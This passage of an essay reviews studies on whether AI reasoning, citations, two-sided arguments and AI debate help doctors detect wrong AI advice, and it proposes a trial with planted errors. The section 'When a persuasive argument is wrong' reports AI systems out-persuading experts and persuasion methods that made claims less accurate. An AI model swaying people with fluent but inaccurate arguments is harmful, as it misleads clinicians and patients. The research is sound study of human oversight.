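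Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify its errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice less often than those who saw a list of possible diagnoses, but about as often as those who saw only one diagnosis. Part of the gain in accuracy probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this statistically, but it had no significant benefit when they compared only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

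The radiologists don't seem to have checked the reasoning closely either. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8 per cent of the time if the reasoning was sound and 94.0 per cent if it contained errors. But they may have agreed with the diagnosis for their own reasons.

The result for the list is more worrying for proposals to show doctors several options. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses look like a complete set, so people stop thinking of others. Radiologists also tended to follow the top entry, as the specialists in the Serbian trial did. But the list gave a short justification for each diagnosis, not the evidence for and against it, so the study did not test Miller's proposal.

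Citations give a doctor something more definite to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether the cited sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

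Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones. Whether they changed their minds depended heavily on the citations:

| | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept her own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

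Physicians had good reason to give weight to the citations. CORA was right on 92.9 per cent of the questions for which most physicians found a supporting citation, and on 65.8 per cent of the rest. But relying on citations also led physicians to abandon a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Nobody assigned the citations at random, and a physician who already doubted her answer may have been more willing to think that a source supported CORA's. The numbers are also small. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about linking each argument to its source, as Vasileiou and colleagues propose. A link to a real passage can make a wrong argument harder to reject unless the reader can tell whether the passage applies to her patient.

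### Evidence on both sides

Le and colleagues tested Miller's proposal more directly, though with laypeople, in experiments where participants judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. Those who saw evidence for and against all three prices were less likely to agree with a wrong prediction than those who saw a recommendation with its evidence. A third group, which saw the evidence for the model's prediction but not the prediction itself, was more likely to disagree with correct predictions.

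The participants' comments suggest that people who saw evidence on both sides concentrated on it more than on their own background knowledge. That did no harm with house prices, but in Henderson, a nurse who looked only at the evidence on the screen would have missed the dialysis catheter.

Kornowicz (2024) got a less encouraging result in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, using 20 facts about each stranger. The help came from a simple model that was right about 75 per cent of the time. The error score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth, so lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25.

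| Help | Average error score | Average time per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 seconds |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 seconds |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 seconds |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 seconds |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 seconds |

The differences in error could be due to chance, but the extra time was statistically significant. In the last group, which came closest to Miller's design, only 57 of 91 people opened the evidence every time. Participants with no help mentioned an average of 3.1 facts when they described how they had decided, compared with 1.6 in the last group, so the last group may have relied on the software for some of their thinking.

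The two sets of experiments differ in several ways. Kornowicz gave participants 20 facts instead of six, and his model was hardly better than they were, so they had little to gain from following its advice. He also did not distinguish accepting wrong advice from rejecting right advice.

The strongest result for two-sided argument comes from research on debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two language models argue for opposite answers to a question about a story. People who could not read the story chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after following the debate, compared with 60 per cent without it. The debaters could quote the story, and software verified the quotations. But these judges relied entirely on what the debaters told them, whereas a doctor can examine the patient and may know something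 that neither side has mentioned.

Tests of argumentative explanations have mostly measured understanding and trust, not whether people catch mistakes. Rago's *A Little of That Human Touch* reports that people understood and trusted a film recommender more after it gave them argumentative explanations, whether as text, a table or a conversation. Vasileiou and colleagues cite a medical study showing that the format of an explanation affects how well patients and physicians understand and trust it. In 2026, Vasileiou and colleagues still listed as open questions whether people make fewer errors with argument-based software and how easily they can find and correct its mistakes.

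Evidence from courts is less direct. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2023) describes a field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomized whether a judge saw a risk score before deciding on a defendant's release. The score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Because the trial compared a score with no score, it can't show whether arguments would help a judge notice a wrong score. Testing that would require invented cases, because no court could plant errors in a real defendant's file.

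### When a persuasive argument is wrong

An argument can also make bad advice more convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, even though some of the explanations contained errors.

The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), found that the methods that made language models more persuasive about politics also tended to make their claims less accurate.

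Some of these findings won't apply in a hospital. The models were instructed to change people's minds, which clinical software normally isn't. A clinician can check test results and is responsible for a patient, unlike someone deciding whether to give to charity. A specialist also knows far more about her field than most people know about a political issue.

The qualities that make a model persuasive can also sway professionals. A fluent argument with many specific facts takes time to check, and a busy doctor may take the detail as a sign of quality. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study were judging questions in their own field, yet apparent support from a source was still associated with giving up correct answers.

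Supporters of argumentation can reply that their systems also show the opposing case, and the debate experiment partly supports this reply. Khan and colleagues found that people judged more accurately when the debaters were more persuasive, because this also helped the debater arguing for the truth. This protection depends on both sides being argued well, which may not happen when one language model writes all the arguments, as with the weak case against the claim about Kepler's works. Hospitals could guard against this by having a second model, or a specialist, write the case against each recommendation.

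### The time it takes to check

A doctor who spends 15 seconds on each argument needs nine minutes to read a graph that covers nine treatments with four arguments each. If she could think the case through herself in five minutes, she will either ignore the graph or look only at the top score. Either way, the graph helps her no more than a bare recommendation would.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. A long argument graph could therefore increase over-reliance even if every argument were clear. Vasileiou and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether inspecting and correcting arguments takes longer than working alone. Extra time isn't always wasted, since *AI Consilium* describes a trial in which physicians using GPT-4 spent longer on patient-care tasks but did them better.

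The software could make checking faster by showing only the arguments that, if rejected, would reverse the recommendation. For the 85-year-old man in the ArgEval test, the doctor would confirm from the scan that surgeons can't safely remove his tumour, which she could do in less than a minute. But she could miss an error if the software left out an argument that mattered.

Another option is to have doctors decide before they see the advice, as Chanda and colleagues did. Le and colleagues' review of earlier research found that this reduces over-reliance. It also found that radiologists who worked this way were less likely to use advice that was more accurate than they were. With this approach, the software saves no time on the first decision.

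### A trial that would settle the matter

The trial would give doctors the same cases and the same recommendations, some with planted errors, and randomly assign each doctor to one of three formats:

- **A bare recommendation.**
- **A free-text rationale**, which puts the reasons into ordinary prose.
- **Contestable arguments**, for and against, which the doctor can change and have the software recalculate.

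The rationale and the arguments should contain the same facts, so that the trial compares format and not information. A fourth group without software would show how many of the cases doctors get right alone. Everyone should have the same total time, set at what a clinic would allow. Most of the recommendations should be right, because doctors who expect an error in every second case will search harder than they would at work.

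The planted errors should vary in kind. One recommendation might rest on a misread test result, another on a guideline passage that doesn't apply to the patient, and another on an argument scored far too high. In some cases, the decisive fact should appear only in the patient's notes or on a scan and in none of the arguments.

Researchers would report separately how often doctors accepted wrong advice, how often they rejected right advice, and how long they took. The researchers would also need to count the cases in which a doctor made a good recommendation worse by editing a sound argument, which can't happen with the other two formats.

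Such a trial would have to be larger than most so far. Suppose doctors accept 35 per cent of wrong recommendations that come with a rationale, and arguments would reduce this to 25 per cent. Researchers would need about 330 decisions on wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Chanda and colleagues' figures for resisting wrong advice come from 48 such decisions. If each doctor saw six planted errors, each group would need at least 55 doctors, and probably more, because one doctor's decisions tend to be similar.

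The results would support the argument-based prediction if, in the time allowed, doctors in the third group accepted fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting more right ones. If they rejected more of both, the format would only have made them more suspicious. They might also catch the misread test results but miss the facts that appeared only in the notes. In that case, a hospital could use the arguments to check the software's reasoning but would still have to give staff time to read the notes and examine the patient.
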